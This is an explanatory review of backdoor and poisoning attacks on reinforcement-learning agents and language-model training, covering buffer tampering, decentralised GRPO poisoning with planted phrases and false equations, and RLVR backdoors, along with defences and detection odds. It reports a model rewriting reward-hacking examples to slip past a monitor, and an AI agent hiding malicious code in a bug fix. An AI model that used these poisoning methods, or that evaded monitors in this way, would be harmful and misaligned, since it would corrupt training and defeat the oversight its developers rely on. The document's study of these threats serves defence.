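The attacker first trains a bad agent on the same data to minimise its return. They then pick 10% of the records at random, add a trigger to each observation, and replace each action with the one the bad agent would take. They also give these records a reward higher than 75% of those in the clean dataset, which is high but still within the normal range. The backdoored agent should then play badly when it sees the trigger, without repeating any one target action.

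Gong and colleagues tested nine algorithms on three simulated robots and a driving task. In the robot tasks, the trigger set three velocity readings to their median values. Without the trigger, the agents' performance fell by 3.4% on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, performance fell by 47% in the driving task and by 54% to 65% in the robot tasks.

Gong and colleagues conclude that no algorithm was immune, but the losses varied widely. One algorithm, IQL, lost 80% of its performance on a hopping robot and only 9% in the driving task. Another lost almost nothing on the hopping robot, but its agent had scored 496 without the trigger, compared with 3,559 for the best clean agent.

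Further training on clean data did little to remove the backdoors. Gong and colleagues continued training for a tenth of the original length on the clean records they had replaced. Performance with the trigger improved by an average of at most 8% in any task.

BAFFLE's poisoning rate of 10% is 400 times that of TrojDRL, but this exaggerates the difference in effort. In a dataset of a million records, the attacker alters 100,000, five times as many as TrojDRL did. In the smaller driving dataset, the attacker alters 10,000, half as many as TrojDRL did.

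An attacker who wants to lower the agent's performance in general, rather than plant a backdoor, may need to change even less of the data. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues reduced performance by 90% by altering 1% of a dataset.

### Choosing the records that matter most

*CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) halved BAFFLE's poisoning rate to 5% by altering only the records with the largest prediction errors. The attacker measures these errors with a value network trained on the clean dataset. The method borrows the idea behind prioritised replay, that a network learns most from records with large errors.

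The trigger sets one sensor reading to its 95th percentile, a value that is normal on its own but unusual in combination with the other readings. The attacker then changes the recorded action slightly in the direction that most lowers its estimated value, and stores a high reward. The attacker leaves the recorded next state unchanged, so, as in an inception attack, the bad action appears to produce the state that the original action produced.

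Zhao and colleagues tested three algorithms designed to distrust actions that are missing from the data. CQL lowers its value estimates for such actions, IQL avoids evaluating them, and BCQ chooses only actions similar to recorded ones. These precautions are less useful when the attacker has put the bad actions into the dataset. The table shows average returns without the trigger and with the trigger at every tenth step:

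| Task | Algorithm | BAFFLE (10%), no trigger | BAFFLE, trigger | CS-GBA (5%), no trigger | CS-GBA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | CQL | 3,402 | 1,336 | 3,430 | 452 |
| Walker2d | IQL | 1,227 | 511 | 1,429 | 141 |
| Walker2d | BCQ | 2,052 | 1,081 | 2,035 | 372 |
| HalfCheetah | CQL | 4,695 | 2,944 | 4,726 | 2,873 |
| HalfCheetah | IQL | 4,641 | 3,367 | 4,672 | 2,395 |
| HalfCheetah | BCQ | 4,591 | 3,569 | 4,607 | 3,288 |
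| Hopper | CQL | 951 | 29 | 1,941 | 33 |
| Hopper | IQL | 1,006 | 37 | 1,057 | 35 |
| Hopper | BCQ | 2,157 | 2,043 | 2,174 | 1,139 |

CS-GBA altered half as many records as BAFFLE and did at least as much damage in nearly every row of the tables, but it relied on frequent triggers. On Walker2d with CQL, the return fell by 87% when the trigger appeared every 10 steps and by 8% when it appeared every 20. The tables omit the variation between training runs, so small differences may not be meaningful.

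Choosing surprising records made a large difference in some settings. With the trigger every 10 steps, CQL agents on Walker2d had a return of 2,972 when the attacker chose records at random and 452 when the attacker chose those with the largest errors. But when the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, the two returns were almost the same, at 1,803 and 1,791.

Zhao and colleagues measured the errors before altering the records, so this comparison shows which records are worth corrupting. It doesn't show whether a learner would draw the corrupted versions more often, and therefore whether prioritised replay would help a backdoor.

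Altering more records made the attack easier to notice. When Zhao and colleagues raised the rate to 10%, the CQL agent's return without the trigger fell from 3,430 to 2,382 on Walker2d, and from 1,941 to 937 on Hopper.

### Attacks on algorithms that use replay buffers

Offline results don't transfer directly to DQN, which keeps adding clean experience to its buffer. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Its attacker can read and change transitions in the victim's buffer. During training, the attacker raises the false reward if the agent is learning the backdoor too slowly and lowers it if the agent's normal performance suffers. The attacker also replaces some recorded actions with the target action.

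Two of the three algorithms Ma and colleagues tested learn from replay buffers. DDPG handles continuous actions, such as motor forces, and MADDPG extends it to several agents that learn together. The third was PPO. The table compares UNIDOOR's success rate with that of TrojDRL's fixed rewards of +1 and −1, on all the tasks for DDPG and MADDPG and on three simulated robots for PPO:

| Algorithm | Task | UNIDOOR | Fixed reward |
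|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Predator-prey | 78.2% | 2.8% |
| DDPG | WorldCom | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| MADDPG | Predator-prey | 62.3% | 3.8% |
| MADDPG | WorldCom | 65.4% | 16.8% |
| PPO | Hopper | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| PPO | Reacher | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| PPO | Half Cheetah | 97.0% | 95.2% |

These results show that an attacker can plant a backdoor in an agent that learns from a replay buffer. Ma and colleagues ran DDPG and MADDPG only on games with several agents, and PPO only on tasks with one, so the comparison doesn't show that replay makes simple attacks fail. The difference in the last column could instead come from the games, from having several agents learn at once, or from how the algorithms choose actions. The study also didn't vary how long the buffer kept its records.

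Without action replacement, UNIDOOR's average success rate in the multi-agent games fell from 53% to 10%. These averages include harder tests with several backdoors at once. An agent with continuous actions rarely takes the target action by chance, so without replacement the attack has few examples to reward.

UNIDOOR also needs more than write access to stored records, because the attacker measures the backdoor's progress by showing the agent a trigger during training and observing its response. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this step doesn't work for an attacker who can only edit the buffer.

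*TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes storing altered transitions in a "replay buffer", but all three algorithms it tests are on-policy. The attacker chooses when to start, which sensor reading to change and what value to give it. Averaged over nine tasks, the attack succeeded 94% of the time against PPO and 63% against A2C, which normally uses each batch only once.

This would be expected if reuse helps a backdoor, but the A2C agents also learned the ordinary task less well, averaging 69% of the normalised score compared with 90% for the PPO agents. A2C may simply have learned everything more slowly, including the backdoor.

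The published pseudocode for SleeperNets and Q-Incept includes a replay memory, but their main experiments used PPO. Neither UNIDOOR nor TooBadRL tested DQN. None of the four studies measured whether using an altered record eight times over a long period plants a backdoor more reliably than using it four times and then discarding it.

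## Does the same weakness exist in the training of language models?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and these models learn from stored records, mostly text, much as a PPO agent does. In a 2025 experiment, a participant who supplied a quarter of the text taught the other participants' models to put a planted phrase in almost every answer, but the phrase appeared without any trigger. There seems to be no published study in which an attacker plants a triggered backdoor by tampering with a language model's experience buffer.

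### What a stored record contains

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement-learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

Generation machines run a copy of the model and write several answers, called completions, to each prompt. A scoring program gives each completion a reward, often by checking the final answer to a maths problem or by running tests on a piece of code. Each record contains the prompt, the completion, the log-probability of each token and the reward. A training machine reads a batch of these records, updates the weights and sends the new weights back to the generation machines.

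Many developers use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a variant of PPO that doesn't estimate values. It compares completions of the same prompt with each other instead. If completion $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model writes four completions and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct completion has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. If an attacker changed one of the zeros to a 1, that completion's advantage would rise to 1, and the advantage of the correct one would fall from 1.73 to 1. One altered reward therefore changes how the model learns from every completion in the group.

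### Where the training programs keep these records

slime is an open-source training program whose developers say it trained the GLM models from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.2. It has a component called the Data Buffer, which passes completions from the generation software to the training software. Other teams have built their own programs on slime, including vime, which keeps the same buffer design.

The customisation guide for slime, *自定义指南*, lists 21 settings that each name a function for the program to run. One function can remove records from the buffer before training, and another can change rewards before the program computes advantages. A third converts the records into their final form, so it could rewrite their tokens, rewards or log-probabilities.

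Developers who train language models with slime need their own functions for ordinary work, such as discarding poor completions. They keep these functions in separate files that their settings point to. An attacker could put malicious buffer code in one of these files, and a reviewer who compared the installed copy of slime with the official release would find no difference, because the file isn't part of slime.

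verl, another open-source program, gained a new data store called TransferQueue in April 2026. Before that, one controlling program had to handle all the data, which slowed training down. According to verl's *TransferQueue Data System*, the store has a row for each sample and a column for each field, and can spread the data over several machines. A program can update one field of one row without touching the rest.

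This precision would help an attacker tamper with records, since they could change a reward without changing the text. They would first need write access to the store, for example through a stolen password or a security flaw in the training software.

*Trinity-RFT* (2025) describes a program made up of an explorer that generates experience, a buffer and a trainer. The buffer can be a temporary queue or a permanent SQLite database, and it can include records from other sources, such as human experts. Altered records in a permanent database could affect later training runs, just as altered records in a saved replay buffer could.

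Stored log-probabilities are less useful for detecting tampering in language model training than in a small PPO program, where every importance ratio should equal 1 before the first update. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the generation and training software can compute different probabilities from identical weights. The main cause in that model is its router, which selects the parts of the network that process each token and doesn't always select the same ones. An auditor would have to allow for these harmless differences.

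Large differences may still stop an attack. The training program in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) ignores any token whose importance ratio falls outside a set range. An attacker who replaces a token without changing its stored probability creates the same kind of mismatch as a relabelled action in PPO, where it only weakens the false record. A program with this rule could ignore the token.

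### When other people supply the records

In some projects, people who don't know each other generate completions on their own computers and share them. Text is much smaller than a set of network weights, so sharing it takes little bandwidth. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, SAPO (Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization). The researchers work at Gensyn, a company that builds software for decentralised training.

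Each participating computer, or node, trains its own model and broadcasts some of its questions with the correct answers, its model's completions, and instructions for checking them. Other nodes choose which of these to use, compute the rewards themselves, and train on the completions as if their own models had written them, "regardless of how unlikely" those models were to do so.

Amico and colleagues tested SAPO on eight copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which solved logic and arithmetic puzzles. When half of each node's training data came from other nodes, the models earned a total reward of 1,093, which was 94% more than the 562 they earned without sharing. With three quarters of the data from other nodes, the total was 946 and performance fluctuated more.

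Sharing may not account for the whole gain. Unlike the nodes that trained alone, the nodes that shared could discard completions with an advantage of zero, which contribute nothing to training.

Amico and colleagues had also planned to reward the models for formatting their answers correctly, but they dropped this reward because the correct format spread to all the nodes almost immediately without it. The models were copying the format from successful completions. An attacker could try to spread a different pattern in the same way.

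*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* describes grail, a system that also keeps outside contributions for reuse. Its trainer stores verified completions in a replay buffer, samples recent ones more often and removes old ones. A harmful completion that passed verification could therefore affect several updates.

### Why one score rewards every token

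*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) presents what it describes as the first attacks on decentralised GRPO. In these attacks, malicious nodes contribute completions that combine the correct answer with harmful or irrelevant content.

In one example, the question is how much change a customer should get after buying laptops and phones. The completion begins its reasoning with "All hail to the thief", then works through the prices and correctly answers 200. The scoring program checks only the format and the final answer, so the completion earns the full reward.

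GRPO then applies that reward to the whole text. Leaving out clipping and some optional terms, completion $i$ contributes this to the training objective:

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of token $t$. The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ does not depend on $t$, so it is the same for the planted phrase as for the arithmetic. If it is positive, training makes every token more likely.

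The importance ratio doesn't protect the model in this setup. A node that receives a completion as plain text has no stored probabilities, so it uses its own model's current probability as both the numerator and the denominator. The ratio is then 1 even for a token the model would almost never write.

Training may even reinforce the planted phrase more strongly than the rest of the text. When a model assigns probability $p$ to a token, the update to that token's internal score is proportional to $1 - p$. The score of a familiar token with a probability of 0.99 barely changes, while that of an unexpected token with a probability of 0.001 gets nearly the full update. The phrase also appears in every poisoned completion, whereas the arithmetic differs from question to question.

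Finer scoring might not solve the problem. Blagoev and colleagues point out that some systems reward individual steps of a solution, but these systems also check for particular features rather than the meaning of each word.

### How the experiment worked

Blagoev and colleagues trained four nodes together, one of them malicious. They used two related models with 1.5 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 for school maths problems and Qwen2.5-Coder for maths problems solved by writing a program. Each round used 32 prompts with 12 completions each, followed by a single update. They ran each attack for 100 rounds and repeated it five times with different random seeds.

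The nodes divided the work in two ways. In the "horizontal" arrangement, all nodes answered the same prompts, so the malicious node supplied 3 of the 12 completions for each. In the "vertical" arrangement, each node chose its own prompts and wrote all 12 completions for them, so the malicious node controlled 8 of the 32 groups.

The attacker knows how the scoring program works, has the correct answers, and has worked solutions to modify. Blagoev and colleagues tested four attacks:

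| Attack | What the malicious node contributes | Effect on honest nodes' models |
|---|---|---|
| Planted phrase (horizontal) | Correct solutions that begin with the phrase | Almost 100% of completions include it within 40 rounds |
| False equation (vertical) | Solutions in which 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 makes 5 | About 90% success |
| Malicious library (horizontal) | Working programs that use the attacker's library for basic arithmetic | Just over 50% success |
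| Excess length (vertical) | The longest correct completion out of 80 attempts | Completions more than double in length |

For the false equation, the attacker writes "2 × $2 = $5" but uses the true value, 4, in the next step, so the final answer is still correct and earns the reward. The honest models didn't always copy the switch back to the true value. One wrote that 2 + 2 = 5, used the 5 in the rest of its calculation, and gave a wrong answer. The trained models did much worse on questions that involve these sums.

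The success rate of the library attack may understate the danger. The honest models often imported the attacker's library but didn't use its arithmetic functions, and Blagoev and colleagues counted these cases as failed attacks. In Python, importing a library runs any code at its top level, so an attacker might not need the model to use the functions. The attacker could also keep the library harmless during training and add malicious code later.

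Blagoev and colleagues tested two of the attacks, the planted phrase and excess length, without giving the malicious node the correct answers. The node instead generated several solutions to each question and used the most common answer. Both attacks worked about as well as before.

### How much of the data must be malicious?

The malicious node supplied 25% of the completions, a thousand times the 0.025% that Kiourti and colleagues altered in their Atari attack. A poisoned completion has a large advantage when few others in its group are correct, but a small number of poisoned completions has less total influence. Blagoev and colleagues examined this trade-off in a simple case where every poisoned completion earns 1 and every honest one earns 0. If a fraction $x$ of the group is poisoned, the advantage of each poisoned completion is $\sqrt{(1-x)/x}$, and their combined influence is

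$$x\,\hat{A} = \sqrt{x(1-x)}$$

This is largest, at 0.5, when half the group is poisoned. At one fifth it is still 0.4.

Poisoned completions have no influence when they fill the whole group ($x = 1$), because if every completion earns the same reward, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the group. An attacker who controls a whole group does better to fill half of it with gibberish, which earns no reward and so lowers the average, leaving the poisoned half above it.

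The experiments mostly fitted this analysis. The horizontal phrase attack failed when the malicious share was very low. The vertical equation attack worked almost as well with fewer malicious contributions as with more, because the attacker still controlled every completion in some groups.

The attack also becomes harder as the honest models improve. In a group of 12 with three poisoned completions, each poisoned completion has an advantage of 1.73 if all nine honest ones are wrong, but only 0.71 if five of the honest ones are correct. Qwen2.5 1.5B was still learning the task and the required format when the attacks began, which probably helped the attacker.

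Most of the attacks took longer on models with 3 billion parameters, but success rates still passed 50% after about 20 rounds. Blagoev and colleagues didn't test much larger models or models that had already mastered the task.

### Checking the probability of each token

In the first defence, each node runs its own model once over an incoming completion and rejects it if any token falls outside the model's 50 most likely choices. The models generated text by choosing each token from their top 50, so a completion from an honest node should contain no others.

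This stopped the planted phrase and the malicious library. It didn't stop the false equation, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =", even though the model would rarely choose it. It also had no effect on the excess-length attack, because the attacker used completions from the model being trained.

The check works only if all nodes have the same model. In a system like SAPO, where nodes can train different models, one node's model may assign a very low probability to an honest completion from another.

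A stricter check would repeat the generation exactly. If all nodes shared their random seeds and their computers gave identical results, anyone could regenerate a completion and compare the two. Blagoev and colleagues suggest this but didn't build it. (The developers of INTELLECT-2, another model trained with outside contributors, checked completions with a method called TOPLOC.)

A simpler defence is to penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, as some versions of GRPO already do. Blagoev and colleagues found that the penalty barely slowed the phrase attack and made honest training worse.

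### Asking another model to judge the text

The second defence uses a separate model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as a judge. The judge checks each completion for errors and irrelevant material, then accepts or rejects it. The node multiplies the ordinary reward by 1 if the judge accepts the completion and by 0 if it rejects it, so a poisoned completion that the judge rejects gets no reward, even if its final answer is correct.

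The judge stopped the planted phrase and the malicious library completely. The false equation spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it. The excess-length attack still worked because its completions were correct and relevant. Blagoev and colleagues suggest limiting the number of tokens for each task, but a limit could also cut off honest solutions that need more tokens.

They also measured how often different judges accepted completions. The honest ones were reference solutions from the maths dataset, without the few that contained mistakes:

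| Judge | False equation accepted | Planted phrase accepted | Honest solution accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 14 billion | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion, no written reasoning | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 32 billion | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The judge in the main experiment caught nearly all the poisoned completions but also rejected a quarter of the honest ones. The larger judge accepted more of the honest completions and caught the false equation slightly more often, but it missed more than a third of the planted phrases. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that larger models concentrate on the task and ignore irrelevant additions.

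Using the model being trained as its own judge didn't work. The training rewarded it for good solutions but never for correct judgments, and it ended up accepting everything.

None of the attackers tried to evade these defences. An attacker who knew about the judge could add text designed to make it accept the completion. Blagoev and colleagues leave this to future work.

### How this differs from the Atari attacks

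Most of these attacks don't create a backdoor in the sense used for the Atari agents. Anyone who tried a model that begins its answers with "All hail to the thief" would notice the problem. The false equation is closer to a backdoor, because it appears only when a question involves adding or multiplying 2 and 2, but a tester could easily come across such an ordinary calculation.

The attacker has less control over the reward here than in the Atari attacks, where they could store a reward of +1 with any action. Each honest node computes the reward itself, so the attacker has to contribute text that scores well. This rules out planting a behaviour that usually leads to wrong answers, unless the attacker can hide it inside correct ones.

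The attacker doesn't run any code on the honest nodes' computers or edit their stored data. The attack is closer to tampering with records than to malicious buffer code, but the records are poisoned before they reach the buffer. An auditor who confirmed that nobody had changed the records after they arrived would not find the attack.

This route exists only where outsiders can contribute completions. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) excludes the attack from its scope because it assumes one trusted operator runs all the machines. It also argues that GRPO resists attacks on human preference data because GRPO doesn't use any. A company that generates all its own completions would be safe from malicious contributors, but an attacker could still try to compromise its buffer code or gain write access to its records.

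### Triggered backdoors in 2026

Several studies from 2026 plant triggered backdoors in language models that go through reinforcement learning, but they use other parts of the pipeline.

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added about 200 poisoned prompts to the training set, roughly 2% of the total. Each combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request. If the model refused the request, the prompt led it to stop without solving the problem, so refusing earned no reward. The model wrote its own completions, and an uncompromised program scored them.

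After training on maths problems with GRPO in verl, five models gave harmful answers to 64% to 76% of test requests containing the trigger, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained on clean data. Blagoev and colleagues had already shown that attackers can target reinforcement learning through completions, although Guo and colleagues write that attackers can do so only through rewards or prompts.

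*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which several participants each hold some of a model's layers. A malicious participant altered the weights of its own layers. When a prompt included the trigger word "SUDO", the model complied with 94% of unsafe requests, and with about 60% even after further safety training. The experiment trained the model on example answers. Ersoy and colleagues expect the attack to work with reinforcement learning too, but did not test this.

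In *MirageBackdoor* (2026) and *ReShift* (2026), the attacker controls the training itself, and so has no need to tamper with a buffer.

An attacker may not need access to any part of the reinforcement-learning stage. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a very weak backdoor by adding poisoned examples to an earlier stage of training. The examples taught the model to send a question to the attacker's server when the prompt contained a trigger, a common instruction to answer with a single letter.

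The model almost never used the server at first. But the server returned correct answers, so the few completions that used it earned more reward, and ordinary GRPO training made them more common. On new questions with the trigger, the rate of use rose from about 1% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and reached 73% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Without the trigger, it stayed at zero for Qwen3-8B and around 7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

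The attack requires the model to have internet access during training, and the attacker has to keep the server running. But every record in the buffer is genuine, because the model did contact the server and its answer was correct. Comparing the stored records with what happened during generation would therefore reveal no mismatch. An auditor would have to read the completions and notice the calls to an unfamiliar server. When Lai and colleagues asked a language model to look for suspicious behaviour in a sample of completions, only 1 of the 22 it flagged was a real case.

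## Would a compromised buffer go unnoticed in practice?

Nobody seems to have measured how often developers inspect their experience buffers. Indirect evidence suggests that a compromised buffer could escape notice for months. Some errors in a popular library's buffers may have lasted up to a year, and a fault in how Anthropic scored training episodes affected three of its language models. But there seems to be no public report of anyone attacking a real project through its buffer.

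### What the cited studies measured

Vyas and colleagues write that developers treat buffers as black boxes, "seldom inspected or modified". They argue by analogy, citing Langford and colleagues for the point that people rarely examine a model's architecture and then saying that buffers are similar. Their other source, Gu and Dao's *Mamba* paper, doesn't study how developers treat code.

Langford and colleagues didn't measure what developers inspect either. They had already cited *Mamba* for the idea that developers rarely edit architectures, so the citation may have carried over to the claim about buffers. They do say people seldom verify architectures, but they infer this from small differences between public versions of one image classifier.

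Langford and colleagues also ran a user study to test whether people can find a backdoor when they look for one. The 11 participants came from one university's computer science department, and five were undergraduates. They were warned that some models might contain backdoors and had two minutes to examine each model. They found the backdoor in 37% of the 30 cases that had one, and suspected harmless code in 40% of the 25 cases that had none.

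One backdoor relied on letters from other alphabets that look like an "x". The code editor displayed a warning about these letters, but only one of the six people who examined that model found the backdoor. Langford and colleagues call their results anecdotal because the sample was small.

A buffer's code might be easier to review than a network's. Most of it copies arrays in and out of storage, so a few lines that check for white pixels could stand out more than an unusual layer among hundreds. Nobody seems to have tested this either.

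### Programs that should behave alike

Researchers have studied ordinary mistakes in reinforcement-learning code more closely. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) sorts real ones into a taxonomy. One example is a program that has a replay buffer but never makes its agent try random actions. Such a program can run without an error message and store every step correctly, yet the agent learns badly because its experience is too narrow.

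*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares five popular versions of PPO, each trained with the same settings five times on 56 Atari games. With Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's Baselines, the agents outscored a professional human tester in half of the runs. With RLlib and Tianshou, they did so in less than 15% of runs.

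Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers that treated different implementations of the same algorithm as equivalent, for example by using one for some experiments and another for the rest. When they repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of its algorithm, two of the three conclusions they checked changed.

Even the three better versions of PPO differed significantly in nine games. In Atlantis, agents trained with Baselines averaged about 2.1 million points, while those trained with Stable-Baselines3 averaged 0.9 million. Hundal and colleagues read the source code, removed one difference at a time and retrained the agents. They found that Baselines allowed longer episodes. When they gave it the same episode limit as the others, the significant differences disappeared in three games, including Atlantis, but they couldn't explain the differences in the other six.

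The study shows that large differences can persist in widely used code even when they affect the score. None of the causes identified was in a buffer, so it doesn't show that buffers in particular escape inspection. But a backdoor barely affects the score, and if a malicious buffer did lower it slightly, a developer might reasonably attribute the drop to the usual differences between libraries.

### Bugs in Stable-Baselines3's buffers

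Stable-Baselines3's *Changelog* lists several errors in the code that stores or processes experience. It dates each fix but doesn't say when the error was introduced, so the last column below gives the longest time the error could have been in released versions, counting from the release that introduced or rewrote the feature.

| Fixed | Error | Possible duration |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Rollout collection stored incorrect end-of-episode flags | Unknown |
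| October 2020 | The advantage calculation was off by one for the last value | Unknown |
| February 2021 | Replay buffers stored the wrong final observation of an episode | Unknown |
| March 2022 | The replay buffer for observations with several parts normalised its samples incorrectly | Almost 9 months |
| July 2022 | A memory-saving option conflicted with the handling of time limits | Just over a year |
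| June 2023 | A buffer confused two goals when recalculating rewards | 11 weeks, if a rewrite in April 2023 caused it |

The July 2022 conflict shows how such an error can stay hidden. With the memory-saving option on, the replay buffer reads each next observation from the following record instead of storing it separately. When an episode runs out of time, that record belongs to a new episode. The time-limit option makes the learner estimate the value of the next observation as if the old episode had continued, so the learner would probably have used the first observation of the new episode by mistake. Most steps don't end in a timeout, so an agent could still learn fairly well. The library's developers responded by preventing people from using both options together.

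The June 2023 error was in a buffer for hindsight experience replay, a method for tasks with a goal, such as pushing a block to a particular spot. If the robot pushes the block somewhere else, the buffer can change the recorded goal to where the block ended up and recalculate the reward, which gives the agent successful examples to learn from. Even an uncompromised buffer of this kind rewrites both observations and rewards, so a reviewer who sees code doing this has no immediate reason to suspect an attack.

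Automated tests can also miss problems. In November 2024, the developers fixed a buffer test that was supposed to check which processor held the data but had been passing without checking this.

The changelog also casts doubt on the claim that developers seldom modify buffers. Stable-Baselines3 has let users supply their own replay buffer since July 2021 and their own rollout buffer for PPO since November 2023. Its documentation lists a community package of additional buffers. In December 2025, a contributor changed the standard rollout buffer so that it needs less memory. Support for custom buffers helps legitimate users, but it could also let someone install a malicious buffer without altering the library.

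How long an accidental bug goes unnoticed is an imperfect guide to how long an attack would. An attack could last longer, because a bug often makes an agent perform worse, which gives users a reason to investigate, and an attacker tries to avoid this. But an attack could also be found sooner. A bug can look like correct code even to a careful reader, while code that responds to a trigger has no ordinary purpose, so anyone who read it might recognise the problem immediately.

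### A fault that affected three models

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed an error in the training of its language model Claude Mythos Preview. During reinforcement learning, the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Anthropic generally keeps this text away from the programs that calculate rewards, because if the reward depended on the reasoning, the model might learn to write reasoning that looked good and leave out things a safety monitor should see.

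In about 8% of training episodes, the reward programs could read the reasoning anyway. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' behaviour, but thinks it may have affected Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets or to reason without revealing its reasoning.

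The fault was in the training environments rather than a buffer, and no attack was involved. It is still relevant because the training program passed the wrong part of an episode to the scoring code, and the models kept training without any obvious failure.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also describes an earlier, separate error of the same kind, which exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6. Redwood guesses that someone who knew what to look for could have found the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random inputs to the reward programs.

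The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none of them is

$$(1 - 0.08)^{100} \approx 0.0002$$

The same method would be much less useful against the Atari attack by Kiourti and colleagues, which altered 0.025% of the records. A sample of 100 would miss every altered record 97.5% of the time. A reviewer would need to sample about 12,000 records for a 95% chance of including even one, and would then have to recognise it.

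Similar problems appeared later in 2026. According to Webull's summary of an Anthropic report, Anthropic estimated that reasoning had leaked into reward calculations in at least 2.7% of episodes for two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and aims to reduce this to below 0.1%. Another bug, which Anthropic found and fixed during training, taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviours that it should only have learned to flag. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also published a review in which Claude noted that a system for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some test material had leaked into the training data.

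All of these cases come from one company, Anthropic, which chose to publish them, so they don't show how common such faults are elsewhere. Anthropic does check environments before training and uses automated monitoring to examine episodes during training, and it found and fixed numerous problems this way. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company says that some high-risk environments will remain paused until someone can review them manually.

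Anthropic also tested its monitoring on known examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without properly doing the task. The monitoring flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as severe problems. Mythos Preview then rewrote examples that the monitoring had caught reliably. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of them below the threshold for a severe problem.

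This kind of monitoring would probably help against records that contain strange text, such as the planted phrase in the decentralised training experiments. It might not help against an altered reward, because if an attacker raised the score of an ordinary answer, the monitor could read the whole episode and find no misbehaviour.

### How an attacker could get in

A malicious buffer has to reach the victim's computer first. Two well-known attacks on other software show how this could happen.

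In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. PyTorch's nightly test version had a component with the same name, and when people installed that version, the installer downloaded the attacker's package instead of the real one. The package stole files and other information from their machines. Because it could run code there, it could also have altered a buffer.

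XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in many Linux systems. A contributor spent about two years earning the trust of its maintainer, then added a backdoor to versions released in early 2024. On affected systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands through the remote login service. An attacker with that access to a training server could have changed its buffer code or its stored records.

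The engineer Andres Freund discovered the XZ backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. A slowdown might also reveal a complicated buffer attack. Q-Incept's second network, for example, slowed training on Q\*bert by about 30%. A simple check for white pixels would add far less time.

One of the more recent attacks on AI software compromised LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* cites this attack as a realistic example of the danger. LiteLLM doesn't normally handle a reinforcement learner's buffer, but a malicious version installed in the same environment as a training program could still interfere with the buffer.

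AI systems may make such attacks easier to attempt. According to ai.rud.is (2026), an AI agent tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project.

Attackers can also target the training machines directly. Ray is a system for running programs across many computers, and it includes the RLlib library. Anyone who can reach a Ray cluster's job interface may be able to run code on the cluster, so Ray's developers advise keeping clusters on private networks. The security company Oligo reported in 2024, and again in November 2025, that attackers were taking over clusters left open to the internet, largely to mine cryptocurrency. If such a cluster was running RLlib, the intruders could have altered its buffers or replaced the buffer code. Oligo did not report that anyone did this.

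An attacker could also use a saved buffer file. Stable-Baselines3 saves replay buffers in Python's pickle format, which can run code when someone opens the file, so a developer who loads a stranger's buffer might be exposed to malicious code as well as tampered records. Because of the same weakness, people who use the library's companion tool to download models from Hugging Face have had to confirm since March 2024 that they trust the code.

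The Stable-Baselines3 developers also made loading network weights safer in that release. They reversed the change a month later because it caused problems with older versions of PyTorch, and restored the safer setting for saved models in April 2026. They evidently knew about the risk, but took two years to find a fix they could keep.

### Why someone might notice

Popular libraries have many users who could find a malicious change. When Hundal and colleagues counted, about 8,200 people had starred Stable-Baselines3 on GitHub and about 4,600 had starred CleanRL. People outside the core team do find mistakes in this code, and the changelog credits individual contributors with several of the buffer fixes in the table, including the one for the advantage calculation.

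People can star a library without reading its code, though. RLlib had the most stars in the comparison, at 31,600 (for all of Ray), but was one of the two libraries that performed poorly. Some popular libraries are also unmaintained. Baselines had 15,400 stars, but its developers last updated it in 2020.

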